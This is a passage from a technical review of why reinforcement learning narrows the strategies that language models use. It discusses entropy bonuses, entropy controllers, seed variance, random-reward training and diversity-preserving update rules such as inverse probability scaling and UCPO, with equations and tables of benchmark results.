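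The sweep on the smallest model gives no clearer sign of a benefit. The model's average score, excluding AIME 2025, was 81.85% with GRPO alone and ranged from 80.31% to 82.04% with a bonus. The lowest average came from the smallest coefficient, 0.0005, and the highest from the next one, 0.001. With 0.0005, the model solved three fewer AIME problems than with GRPO alone, but four more AMC 2023 problems. A real effect of the coefficient would probably show a more regular pattern. The main comparison for this model uses 0.001, the best coefficient in the sweep, and even that brought almost no gain.

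Lochab and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers, using the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that don't appear in the other correct answers to the same problem. Averaged over the benchmarks, this share fell from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.154 with the bonus. It fell by about a fifth on each of AMC, MATH and OlympiadBench, and rose slightly on AIME.

This measure counts a rearranged equation as new, even if the strategy is the same. It also tends to fall when there are more correct answers to compare, because each expression then has more chances to appear elsewhere. That probably doesn't explain the drop, since the bonus changed accuracy only slightly on two models and lowered it on the third. The result is evidence against the idea that the bonus makes correct answers more varied, but it doesn't show how many strategies the models lost.

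The bonus did better in the toy task, where three of 20 outputs were correct. It kept the correct outputs in balance, although the share of wrong outputs grew with the coefficient β. This growth is expected from the theoretical optimum, where the 17 wrong outputs have a combined share of 0.03% at β = 0.1 and 3.7% at β = 0.2. Each output in the toy task is a separate mode with its own logit, whereas most of the entropy in a language model comes from choices that have nothing to do with the strategy.

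### Why synonyms survive and strategies don't

Suppose an early token commits an answer to strategy A, which succeeds 60% of the time, or to strategy B, which succeeds 50% of the time. Treat this token as a choice between two logits of its own, and let the success rates stay fixed. GRPO divides the difference of 0.1 by a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the reward and the bonus balance when

log(π_A/π_B) = 0.1/(0.5c)

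At c = 0.005, the log-ratio is 40 and the odds are more than 10¹⁷:1 in favour of A, so the policy will practically never sample strategy B. Keeping the split at 90:10 would require c = 0.09, nine times the value at which entropy exploded in both coefficient sweeps.

Suppose the model later chooses between two synonyms that lead to a correct answer equally often. The reward doesn't favour either, so the bonus pulls them towards equal probability. A fixed bonus thus preserves variety in choices that don't affect success, but lets the model lose strategies that are only slightly less reliable. If two strategies succeed equally often, the bonus favours an even split, but sampling noise can still outweigh it.

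Losing B would barely change the average token entropy, as in the earlier example of two strategies that differ only in their first token. In a 1,000-token answer, losing one of two equally likely strategies lowers the average by 0.0007 nats per token if nothing else changes.

In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six training methods, token entropy also predicted accuracy poorly. GTPO, a GRPO variant, brought token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The smaller model still scored 61.0% on the MATH500 benchmark and the larger model 71.0%, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. The two GTPO models also kept 84% and 86% of their initial effective number of correct modes.

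Very low entropy may still have been a sign of lost modes. Of the methods with reported results, GTPO kept the fewest modes at both sizes and had the lowest pass@64, at 85.6% and 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO at both sizes. None of the six methods adds a plain entropy bonus, so we can't tell from this comparison how one would have affected the number of strategies.

Yu and colleagues also found that token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones in all 12 trained models. This might only mean that hard problems produce both more errors and more uncertainty, so they repeated the comparison within problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The difference remained in all 12 models, although in two of them it was small enough to be due to chance. High average entropy can therefore mean that a model is still making mistakes, rather than that it can solve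 problems in several ways.

### Image models with constant entropy

In some image generators, an ordinary entropy bonus has no effect. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies text-to-image models based on flow matching, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. During reinforcement learning, each step samples from a Gaussian distribution. The network sets only the mean, and the variance follows a fixed schedule. Since the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, training can't change the entropy, and the gradient of the bonus is zero.

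Images can become more alike even when the entropy stays the same. For example, a model's final step might add a little noise around one of two means, one for a portrait facing left and one for a portrait facing right. If training moves both means to the left-facing portrait, the noise at that step is unchanged, but the model no longer produces the right-facing portrait. Tan and colleagues observed this kind of loss during training. The entropy stayed almost constant while the images became less varied, both in their pixels and in the features that a reward model uses to judge them.

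Adding up the entropy of all the steps doesn't help. The starting noise and every step have fixed entropy, so the entropy of the whole path from noise to picture is constant too. Different paths can end in similar pictures, just as differently worded answers can use the same strategy. Tan and colleagues therefore propose measuring spread in a space of perceptual features instead.

Their explanation for the loss of variety is less convincing than their observation. They write the policy gradient as the gradient of

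−KL(p‖p_A) + KL(p‖p_old)

where p_old is the policy before the update and p_A is p_old with each path's probability multiplied by the exponential of its advantage and rescaled. They call the first term mode-seeking, meaning that it favours a single peak, and say that the second holds the policy near p_old. But maximising a positive KL term rewards distance from p_old. The entropy of p also cancels between the two terms, which leaves only the average advantage minus a constant. The formula therefore restates that training raises the reward and doesn't explain why the policy settles on one peak.

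### Adjusting the coefficient during training

He and colleagues responded to the unreliable fixed coefficients with a controller that aims to keep the average token entropy at or above a target. It stores a coefficient c, which starts at zero, and at each training step it does the following:

1. It estimates the current entropy from the sampled answers.
2. If the entropy is at or below the target, it applies the bonus with the stored coefficient. Otherwise, it switches the bonus off for this step.
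3. For the next step, it raises c by a fixed amount if the entropy is below the target and lowers c by the same amount if it is above.

They set the target to 0.2 nats per token and the adjustment to 0.005. If entropy starts above the target, the rule as written makes c negative, and the bonus would penalize entropy when it first fell below the target. Their loss requires a coefficient of at least zero, so the example below doesn't let c go below zero.

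| Step | Measured entropy | Stored c | Coefficient applied | c for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.010 |

By the fourth step, the controller applies a coefficient that broke the model in the fixed-coefficient sweep. It can do this because it removes the bonus as soon as entropy passes the target, whereas a fixed bonus keeps pushing entropy up.

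With this controller, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B generally stayed at or above 0.2 throughout training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. He and colleagues also tested the controller in a difficult setting, with four updates on each batch of answers. It prevented the rapid entropy collapse seen without it and improved accuracy, but entropy became unstable. They recommend the controller only for one or two updates per batch.

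These tests measured the average accuracy of single answers, so they don't show whether the controller preserved a range of strategies. A target for token entropy has the same weakness as a fixed bonus, because a model can meet it just by switching between synonyms.

The controller may also be less necessary when training makes only one update per batch. He and colleagues found that entropy declined slowly in that setting without a bonus. After 2,700 steps, one such run scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The released Skywork-OR1-7B, which they trained with the controller, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6%. Other parts of the training may have differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the controller's effect, but the scores are close enough that a large benefit seems unlikely.

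A single update per batch didn't prevent the collapse in the runs by Xu and colleagues described earlier. Those runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rather than a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the starting model may determine whether a single update is enough.

In the one-update runs, He and colleagues also varied the batch from 16 to 64 prompts and the group from 4 to 16 answers per prompt, and the entropy curves looked much the same. If sampling noise caused most of the decline in token entropy, smaller groups should have lost entropy faster. The choice between strategies may still depend on noise, since average token entropy would barely change if the model stopped using one of them.

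## How much do runs that differ only in their seed diverge?

If sampling noise determines which strategy survives, two runs with the same starting model and settings should sometimes end with different strategies. Comparing the runs' entropy can't reveal this, because both may end equally low. A direct test is to repeat a run with a new seed and compare the strategies that remain. This isolates sampling noise only if the new seed changes the sampled outputs and nothing else.

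### What a seed changes

According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), neural-network software typically uses the seed to set a model's initial weights. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a finished checkpoint, so every run begins with the same weights unless the trainer adds small adapter layers with random initial values. A new seed can still change the order of the prompts, the outputs that the model samples, and the rewards if the grader makes random mistakes.

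Runs can diverge even when the model samples nothing during training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the supervised fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds that changed only the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data. The spread in accuracy between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty from testing on 1,000 questions.

Some seed studies repeat only the evaluation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in pass@1. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because a score based on one independent answer to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points. Either way, a gap of a few points between two training runs on such a small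 benchmark may come entirely from randomness in the evaluation.

### Equal scores can hide different modes

Average scores over several benchmarks are often much more stable. *SD-Search* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with five seeds to answer questions using a search engine, and the average score was 42.8% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. In *EchoRL* (2026), three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.6%, and the reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Neither paper compares the strategies that the runs learned.

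Suppose one run on the graph-colouring puzzle ends up always answering 113, and another always answers 331. Both have 100% accuracy, zero entropy, a perfect pass@8 and one effective mode, so we can only tell that they diverged by comparing their answers.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses the average KL divergence per token to compare the next-token distributions of models pretrained with different seeds. It finds that larger models become more alike again late in pretraining, while smaller ones never do. This measure can reveal differences that don't show up in scores. But like average token entropy, it barely changes if two runs differ only in an early token that selects the strategy.

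### A habit that spreads across problems

The most detailed experiment with repeated seeds uses a simplified model of training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies training without a verifier, in which the model samples several answers to each problem and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority. This training can end with the model giving the same answer to every problem. Bingxiang He and colleagues had found that the training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more, and Ding tried to explain why.

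Each problem in the solvable model has two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the probability of + and z its log-odds. With three samples per problem, the expected REINFORCE update is proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This pushes each problem towards its more likely answer. The push is zero at a 50:50 split, peaks at 0.096 at 79:21, and shrinks at more uneven splits.

The problems also share a parameter v, which stands for a habit that affects all answers in the same way:

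z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i belongs to problem *i* alone, and λ is the strength of the shared habit. With N problems and a learning rate of η, the expected motion is

dz_i/dt = (η/N)F(z_i) + ηλ²⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. The first term shrinks as N grows, because training visits each problem less often. The second doesn't, because every visit to any problem updates the habit.

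If half the problems lean towards + and half lean equally far towards −, their pushes on the habit cancel. Suppose a few chance samples then shift all the problems slightly towards +. The splits on the + problems become more uneven, and those on the − problems less uneven. While the splits are less extreme than 79:21, a problem with a more uneven split pushes harder, so the + side outweighs the − side and the shift grows. Once the splits pass 79:21, the shift shrinks.

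The shift therefore has a limited time to grow. If every problem starts with log-odds of +a or −a, a small shift grows by a factor of at most

exp(λ²N ln(0.096/F(a)))

With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5 (a 62:38 split), the factor is about 2 for 128 problems, 16 for 536 and 29,000 for 2,000 problems. With more problems, the habit has more time to spread before the policy has settled on a separate answer for each one.

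Ding simulated this model with 16 to 24 seeds per setting, starting from exactly balanced preferences and 80% accuracy. A run counted as collapsed if more than 75% of the problems came to favour the same answer. For λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, half the runs collapse at a fitted critical number of 536 problems. With far fewer problems, each kept its own preferred answer and accuracy stayed near 80%. With far more, all problems converged on one answer, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999, and accuracy fell to 50%.

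At 584 problems, close to the critical number, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings didn't. The outcome was fixed within about the first 100 of 300 passes over the data. The probability of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems increased three- or fourfold. Repeating a run with new seeds therefore shows little about whether luck can cause collapse unless the settings are near this boundary. Far above it, every run collapses, but luck still decides whether + or − wins. The model treats the two alike, so each should win in about half the runs.

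Ding attributes the differences between runs near the boundary to sampling noise. The seed in these simulations also changes which problems appear together in a batch, but this grouping contributes little. At the starting split of 62:38, the sampled answers account for about 97% of the variance in the shared update.

The amount of noise affected the critical number only weakly. Increasing the batch from 8 to 128 problems at a fixed step size cut the variance of the shared update to a sixteenth, but raised the critical number only from 355 to 765. Because the shift grows exponentially, a smaller initial disturbance needs only a little more growth to have the same effect. He et al. found that batch and group size barely changed the entropy curves of Skywork models. That result is therefore weak evidence against noise as the cause of a run's final strategy.

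When every problem started with a split more extreme than 79:21, the preferred answer to each problem stayed the same in all 288 simulated runs, even when training lasted up to ten times as long. The critical number was almost the same for GRPO (548) as for REINFORCE (536).

The paper also tests a bonus on the average answer distribution, βH(p̄), where p̄ is the probability of + averaged over the batch. It pushes back when the batch as a whole leans towards one answer, but it doesn't stop an individual problem from settling. To stop a small shared shift from growing, β must exceed

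F′(a) / (4[p(1 − p)]²)

where F′(a) is the slope of F. This threshold is 0.44 at a = 0.5 and never exceeds 0.5. Unlike the noise threshold for an ordinary entropy bonus, it doesn't depend on the step size. In the simulations, no run with β of at least 0.5 collapsed, with up to 8,192 problems. At β = 0.25, runs survived with 512 problems and collapsed with 8,192.

Ding then ran 924 experiments on a small Transformer that had to judge whether the first three of six digits summed to more than the last three. Collapse again became more common as the number of problems grew. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

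Results from a modified network support the explanation. Ding forced the network to reverse its preference whenever the two halves of the input were swapped, so it could not learn to favour + on every input. None of the 168 runs with this constraint collapsed. When Ding added back a strong shared bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

Predictions from the untrained network were less successful. The best predictor got the majority outcome right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. A bonus of 0.5 or more again prevented the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network settled on another shared pattern that balanced + and − but was unrelated to the task.

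These experiments show how chance can select one habit for many problems at once, as might happen when a language model comes to prefer algebra to trial and error. But Ding did not test a pretrained language model. A shared habit might also stop spreading earlier with a verifier, because the push toward one of several equally correct answers disappears once the errors do. Under majority voting, the push lasts until each problem has settled.

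### Which format wins?

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, did use a verifier. They also controlled what their models had learned beforehand by pretraining them, at 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and collections of solved problems. Each collection has a recognisable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are ordinary prose. They then trained the models on grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, mostly with PPO, and counted how often each format appeared.

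One format usually became dominant within the first pass through the problems. In the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections, accuracy rose but pass@64 fell slightly by the end.

| Model size | Solved problems in pretraining | Winning format |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | all three collections | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 4 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code |
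| 150 million | TinyGSM, 8 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| 1 billion | all three collections | prose |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, 4 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

The initial share didn't determine the winner. In the second row, TinyGSM won although it started with 28% of the answers and OpenMathInstruct1 with 62%. TinyGSM's higher accuracy could explain that result, because the exact gradient always favours the higher-reward output when choosing between two with fixed rewards. But it can't explain the third row, where the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, yet OpenMathInstruct1 won and overall accuracy fell. In the fourth row, prose won from the smallest initial share, although TinyGSM was more accurate at the start.

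Model size mattered, since the same pretraining data led to different winning formats at the two sizes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in prose. Each format's accuracy can change during training, so a format that starts behind but improves faster could overtake the others, a possibility that a calculation with fixed rewards leaves out.

Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs that differ only in their seed, so the role of luck is uncertain. Runs that differ in other settings give some indirect evidence. GRPO led to the same winner as PPO in each of the first three rows. Removing a small KL penalty also didn't change the winner for two other mixtures, TinyGSM with one pass over OpenMathInstruct1 and TinyGSM with OpenMathInstruct2. If each run had picked one of two formats by a fair coin toss, all five comparisons would have agreed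 only 3% of the time. The model and its training data therefore probably influenced the winner more than the samples did, although five comparisons can't rule out an occasional reversal.

The format that led early in training didn't always become dominant. In one GRPO run, the model seemed about to settle on prose before it switched to TinyGSM code, so an experimenter who stopped the run early would have misidentified the dominant format. Accuracy dropped during the switch.

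### Training on random rewards

Rewards that carry no information can't favour any strategy, so any consistent change must come from another part of the training method. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correctness.

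Under random rewards, the share of the model's answers containing Python code, which it wrote but couldn't run, also rose from 65% before training to an eventual 95.6%. Initially, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. If these accuracies hadn't changed, the shift towards code would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, or roughly half the observed gain.

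Without clipping, random rewards cause only drift, as with Rad and colleagues' grader, whose scores don't depend on correctness. Clipping can turn these random movements into a systematic push. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the effect depends on ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Between the limits, positive and negative advantages cancel on average. When ρ exceeds 1.2, clipping removes the effect of positive advantages, so on average the update pushes the token's probability back down. When ρ falls below 0.8, clipping removes the effect of negative advantages, so on average the update pushes the probability back up.

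This correction is lopsided for likely tokens. A token with an old probability above 83% can receive the upward correction but never the downward one, because it can't reach a ratio of 1.2. At an old probability of 90%, for example, that ratio would require a new probability of 108%. The effect requires several updates on the same batch, since every ratio equals 1 at the first update. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch.

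They removed clipping by switching it off in the code, enlarging the portion of the batch used for each update, or shrinking the batch so that one update covered it. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code reasoning and accuracy within 650 steps. Unclipped runs with different seeds varied widely, and accuracy rose in some and fell in others. With clipping, accuracy rose at all four nonzero reward probabilities tested, from 0.001 to 0.7. This is the pattern to expect if clipping pushes training in one direction and the unclipped runs only drift.

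The unclipped runs are probably the closest published evidence of random drift in a large language model, but they don't isolate the effect of sampled outputs because the rewards are random too. The reward noise also continues indefinitely, unlike the noise under an accurate verifier.

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues made clipping bias their main explanation, but other researchers dispute how much of the accuracy gain it explains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) agrees that clipping favours likely tokens, but attributes the gain to memorised test answers rather than to code reasoning. In support, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on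 AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models.

A third explanation in the review is that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that the gains depend on the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) finds that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, but that lower entropy alone doesn't improve performance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the effect of random-reward training also depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math improves when trained only on mathematics prompts, but with prompts from WildChat, a broad collection of user conversations, it improves little on MATH and gets worse on AMC.

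These disputes mostly concern why accuracy rises. A systematic shift towards likely tokens could raise accuracy if the model's usual approaches work well and lower it if they work poorly. In either case, it could also reduce the number of strategies the model uses.

### A test that isolates sampling noise

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of sampling noise on a large language model's strategies. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer 1 or 2 and compared the surviving answers across seeds, but they also varied the KL penalty, and the base model already favoured 1.

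A suitable test would start about 20 runs from the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser state, prompt order, settings and error-free verifier. Only the random numbers used to sample training answers would differ. A few more runs should share one sampling seed, because parallel hardware can produce small rounding differences even when every seed is the same. If those runs diverge as much as the others, we can't attribute the divergence to sampling.

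Graph colouring is a convenient task because a program can list every correct answer. The experimenter would sample several hundred answers per prompt before and after training, and estimate the share of each colouring. If 256 of the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of that size should not count as a difference between runs.

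A systematic push shows up in the average share over all runs, and noise in the spread between runs. The table shows three idealised outcomes for two correct answers, A and B, that start at 60:40.

| Cause of change | Average final share of A | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 points |
| Push alone, each run ending at 95:5 | 95% | 0 points |
| Drift alone, with A taking over in 60% of runs | 60% | 49 points |

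A single run that ended with A at 95% or more would look much the same in the last two cases, but twenty runs would usually distinguish them. If A had a 60% chance of winning each run, it would win at least 18 of 20 only 0.4% of the time. If a push raised that chance to 95%, A would win at least 18 of 20 92% of the time.

The experiment should also include prompts whose correct answers start with nearly equal probability, since sampling noise is most likely to determine the winner in those cases. To find out when the winner becomes fixed, the experimenter could save one run at several points and start ten continuations from each, all with new samples. If continuations from step 20 end with different winners but those from step 100 all end with the same one, the winner became fixed between those steps.

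The analysis can't treat one run on 128 prompts as 128 independent tests, because a chance change in the weights can affect the outputs on all of them. If the policy drifts separately on each prompt, it should favour different kinds of colouring on different prompts. If the drift is shared, a run should favour the same kind across prompts, such as colourings that begin with the smallest available digit, and another run should favour a different kind.

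Repeating the test with larger groups would show how the amount of noise affects the result, although Ding's simulations suggest the effect could be small. The main obstacle is computing time. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so 20 such runs would need about 3,840 processor-hours. Runs on a 3-billion-parameter model with three-digit answers would need far less.

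## Which changes to the update keep several modes alive?

An entropy bonus counteracts mode collapse, but it also spreads probability over wrong answers and alternative wordings. Several newer methods are meant to be more selective. Some remove the factor that gives likely outputs larger updates, and others change the objective so that it favors a particular split of probability among correct answers. Two others limit the policy's total movement or partly undo it afterwards. As before, calculations without a citation are original to this report and assume one independent logit per output.

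### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which they call inverse probability scaling. The update treats the divisor as a constant. The expected change in the logit of outcome *i* is then proportional to

Σ_k π_k (r_k/π_k)(1[k = i] − π_i) = r_i − π_i R

where R is the sum of all the rewards. The right-hand side is zero for every outcome only when π_i = r_i/R, so each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that the exact gradient leads there. With rewards of 1 and 0, the target is an even split among the correct answers and no errors. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 end at 53:47.

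For two equally rewarded outcomes, the log-ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate −R(π_1 − π_2). If both earn 1 and there are no errors, the pull towards balance is 0.4 when the probabilities are split 60:40 and 1.96 when they are split 99:1. This pull grows as one outcome becomes more likely, whereas the pull of an entropy bonus fades.

Making each output's probability proportional to its reward is a poor target when many outputs have small rewards. If three outputs have a reward of 1 and a million have a reward of 0.001, the million end up with 99.7% of the probability. Restoring balance can also reduce accuracy for a while. If two correct answers have probabilities of 75% and 12.5% and a wrong one has 12.5%, the exact update at first raises the wrong answer's probability because it takes so much from the leading correct answer.

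In practice, the method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose a group of eight colourings contains 113 seven times and 331 once, all correct. GRPO would make no update because all eight rewards are equal. With this method, the scaled rewards are 8/7 for each copy of 113 and 8 for 331, which normalise to advantages of −0.38 and +2.65. These are the advantages GRPO would assign if 331 were the only correct answer. With η = 0.1 and a gradient averaged over the group, the odds of 331 against 113 rise by about 7%.

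At a probability of 1%, however, 331 appears in only 8% of such groups, and a group without it changes nothing. The expected gain for rare answers is therefore again proportional to their probability, the dependence the method was meant to remove.

Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with several equally good peaks, adding entropy regularisation to every method. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of the four peaks, while the scaled version covered all four and was 89% closer to the target distribution. In four dimensions, with 16 peaks, it was only 29% closer.

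Their language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same data. In one task, for example, the model proposes causal graphs that explain a set of interventions. After training Gemma-3 4B, they measured the share of all valid hypotheses that its samples covered. The table also includes FlowRL, a reward-matching method that a later subsection describes.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
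|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains on tasks where a program can recognise repeated hypotheses. But the causal result comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated frequency. When the limit was too low to have any effect, coverage was 17.6% for groups of 4, 41.0% for groups of 16 and 32.1% for groups of 32. The results rise and fall irregularly, although Sinha and colleagues see a clear trade-off between bias and variance in them.

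### Outcomes too numerous to count

If all 64 outcomes in a group are different, each has a frequency of 1/64. Every reward is then multiplied by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation cancels, so the method becomes ordinary GRPO.

This makes the molecule experiment by Sinha and colleagues hard to interpret. They trained a model to write molecules as text, rewarding predicted binding to a coronavirus protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Within 10,000 evaluations, their method found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method for molecule design. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418. In a harder task that allowed only certain reactions, their method found 1,478 distinct molecules above 0.80 within 5,000 evaluations, and REINVENT found 1.

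The baseline was REINVENT rather than GRPO, so the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the scaling. If few molecules in a batch were identical, the switch to GRPO may explain much of the gain. The jump from 1 molecule to 1,478 also suggests that the baseline had trouble finding any good molecules, which is a different problem from losing modes.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace exact counts with a measure of crowding. They represent each outcome as a point y_i and divide its reward by

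ρ_i = Σ_j exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖²/(2h²))

where the sum covers the group and *h* sets how far apart two outcomes can be and still count as similar. If three of four images nearly coincide and the fourth is far away, the three keep about a third of their reward each and the fourth keeps all of it. When *h* is very small, every outcome counts as unique, and when it is very large, all count as the same. The scaling has no effect in either case.

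In a navigation task with four equally good destinations, GRPO always ended at the same one, according to averages over five seeds. If each run had settled on a destination at random, all five would agree only 0.4% of the time, so the task or the starting policy was probably biased toward that destination. With density scaling, each destination received between 23.6% and 25.8% of the samples. The average reward was 4.59, compared with about 3.54 for a policy that matched the target exactly, so the samples were still too concentrated around the destinations' centres.

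Shekhawat and colleagues also trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B to rewrite prompts for an image generator. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images. With a reward that only required the match between image and prompt to exceed 0.2, density scaling raised the Vendi score on COCO dataset prompts from 9.5 to 20.1, but the average match fell from 0.26 to 0.22. With a reward that also graded the match and the image's appearance, the Vendi score rose from 8.8 to 13.0 and the match stayed at 0.24. CADS, which varies the generator's conditioning signal and needs no training, reached 12.9 with a match of 0.26.

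### Shifting weight towards rare correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization, or UCPO, leaves the rewards unchanged and redistributes credit among the correct answers. Let Z be the total probability of correct answers, q its division among them, and u an even division. The objective of Lochab and colleagues is

log Z − τ KL(u‖q)

For any positive τ, its only maximum is an even split among correct answers with no errors. For two correct answers and an error share ε, the exact gradient gives

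d/dt log(π_1/π_2) = (ε − τ)(q_1 − q_2)

The leading mode gains probability while the error rate is above τ and loses it once the error rate falls below τ. At the default τ = 0.2, the modes would start to even out when accuracy passes 80%.

The training algorithm approximates this objective with a group of samples. Each of the *n* correct answers y_i in the group gets the weight

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ v_i/Σ_j v_j, with v_i = 1/π(y_i)

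and an advantage of nA⁺w_i, where A⁺ is the advantage that GRPO would give it. Suppose a group of four contains 113 twice, 331 once and one wrong string. The policy gives 113 a probability of 0.6 and 331 a probability of 0.1, and τ is 0.2. The inverse probabilities of the three correct samples are 1.67, 1.67 and 10.

| Sample | Share of inverse probability | Weight | GRPO advantage | UCPO advantage |
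|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.125 | 0.292 | +0.577 | +0.505 |
| 113 | 0.125 | 0.292 | +0.577 | +0.505 |
| 331 | 0.750 | 0.417 | +0.577 | +0.722 |
| Wrong string | none | none | −1.732 | −1.732 |

The two copies of 113 together get 1.01, so 113 still gains on 331, but at half the rate it would under GRPO. In this group, 331 would gain on 113 only if τ were above 0.4.

UCPO's group update counteracts mode collapse less than its objective suggests. The exact gradient has a term that pulls the leading answer back, but the group update loses this term because GRPO's advantages sum to zero and UCPO preserves their total. For two correct answers and large groups, UCPO multiplies the average push towards the leading answer by 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, the push is 20% weaker but still favours the leading answer, and the reduction is smaller in small groups. When every answer in a group is correct, A⁺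 is zero, so UCPO has nothing to redistribute.

Lochab and colleagues nevertheless report that UCPO kept the three correct outputs of their toy task nearly balanced, with almost no errors. The group formula can't account for a return to balance from an uneven start, so the toy runs may have followed the exact gradient more closely.

With long answers, the weights also become extreme. If the log-probabilities of four correct answers differ by 20 nats or more, the least likely answer accounts for nearly all of the summed inverse probability. At τ = 0.2, it gets a weight of 0.4 and each of the others gets 0.2. That answer may be the least likely only because it is the longest.

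The language-model results still have the highest average pass@64 that Lochab and colleagues report. The table shows averages over the five mathematics benchmarks from their comparison with the entropy bonus.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75% | 39.71% | 74.81% | 78.27% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38% | 47.62% | 79.69% | 83.30% |
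| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05% | 33.94% | 68.37% | 73.19% |

UCPO raised pass@64 in 14 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs, a more consistent gain than the plain entropy bonus gave, though the smallest model lost two points of pass@1. Lochab and colleagues report only one result for each method and model, so the differences include an unknown amount of luck. They also chose τ = 0.2 because it gave the smallest model its best pass@64 on benchmarks that are also in the final comparison. At τ = 0.5, that model's average pass@64 was a point lower than with GRPO.

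### Treating correct and wrong answers differently

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, found that a plain entropy bonus helps on some tasks and hurts on others. It lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on a logic puzzle with an average of 1.5 correct solutions per problem, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems with an average of 3.7. They also tested two versions of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using given integers. The bonus raised pass@8 by 1.0% on the version with an average of 6.5 solutions and by 3.4% on the version with 15.7. These are only four tasks, but the pattern fits the idea that extra randomness helps overall only when problems have many correct answers.

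Their remedy, differential smoothing, encourages spread among correct answers and discourages it among wrong ones. It changes GRPO's advantage A to

- A − γ_p log π(y) if the answer *y* is correct
- A + γ_n log π(y) if it is wrong

A log-probability is negative, so a rare correct answer gets a large bonus and a rare wrong answer a large penalty.

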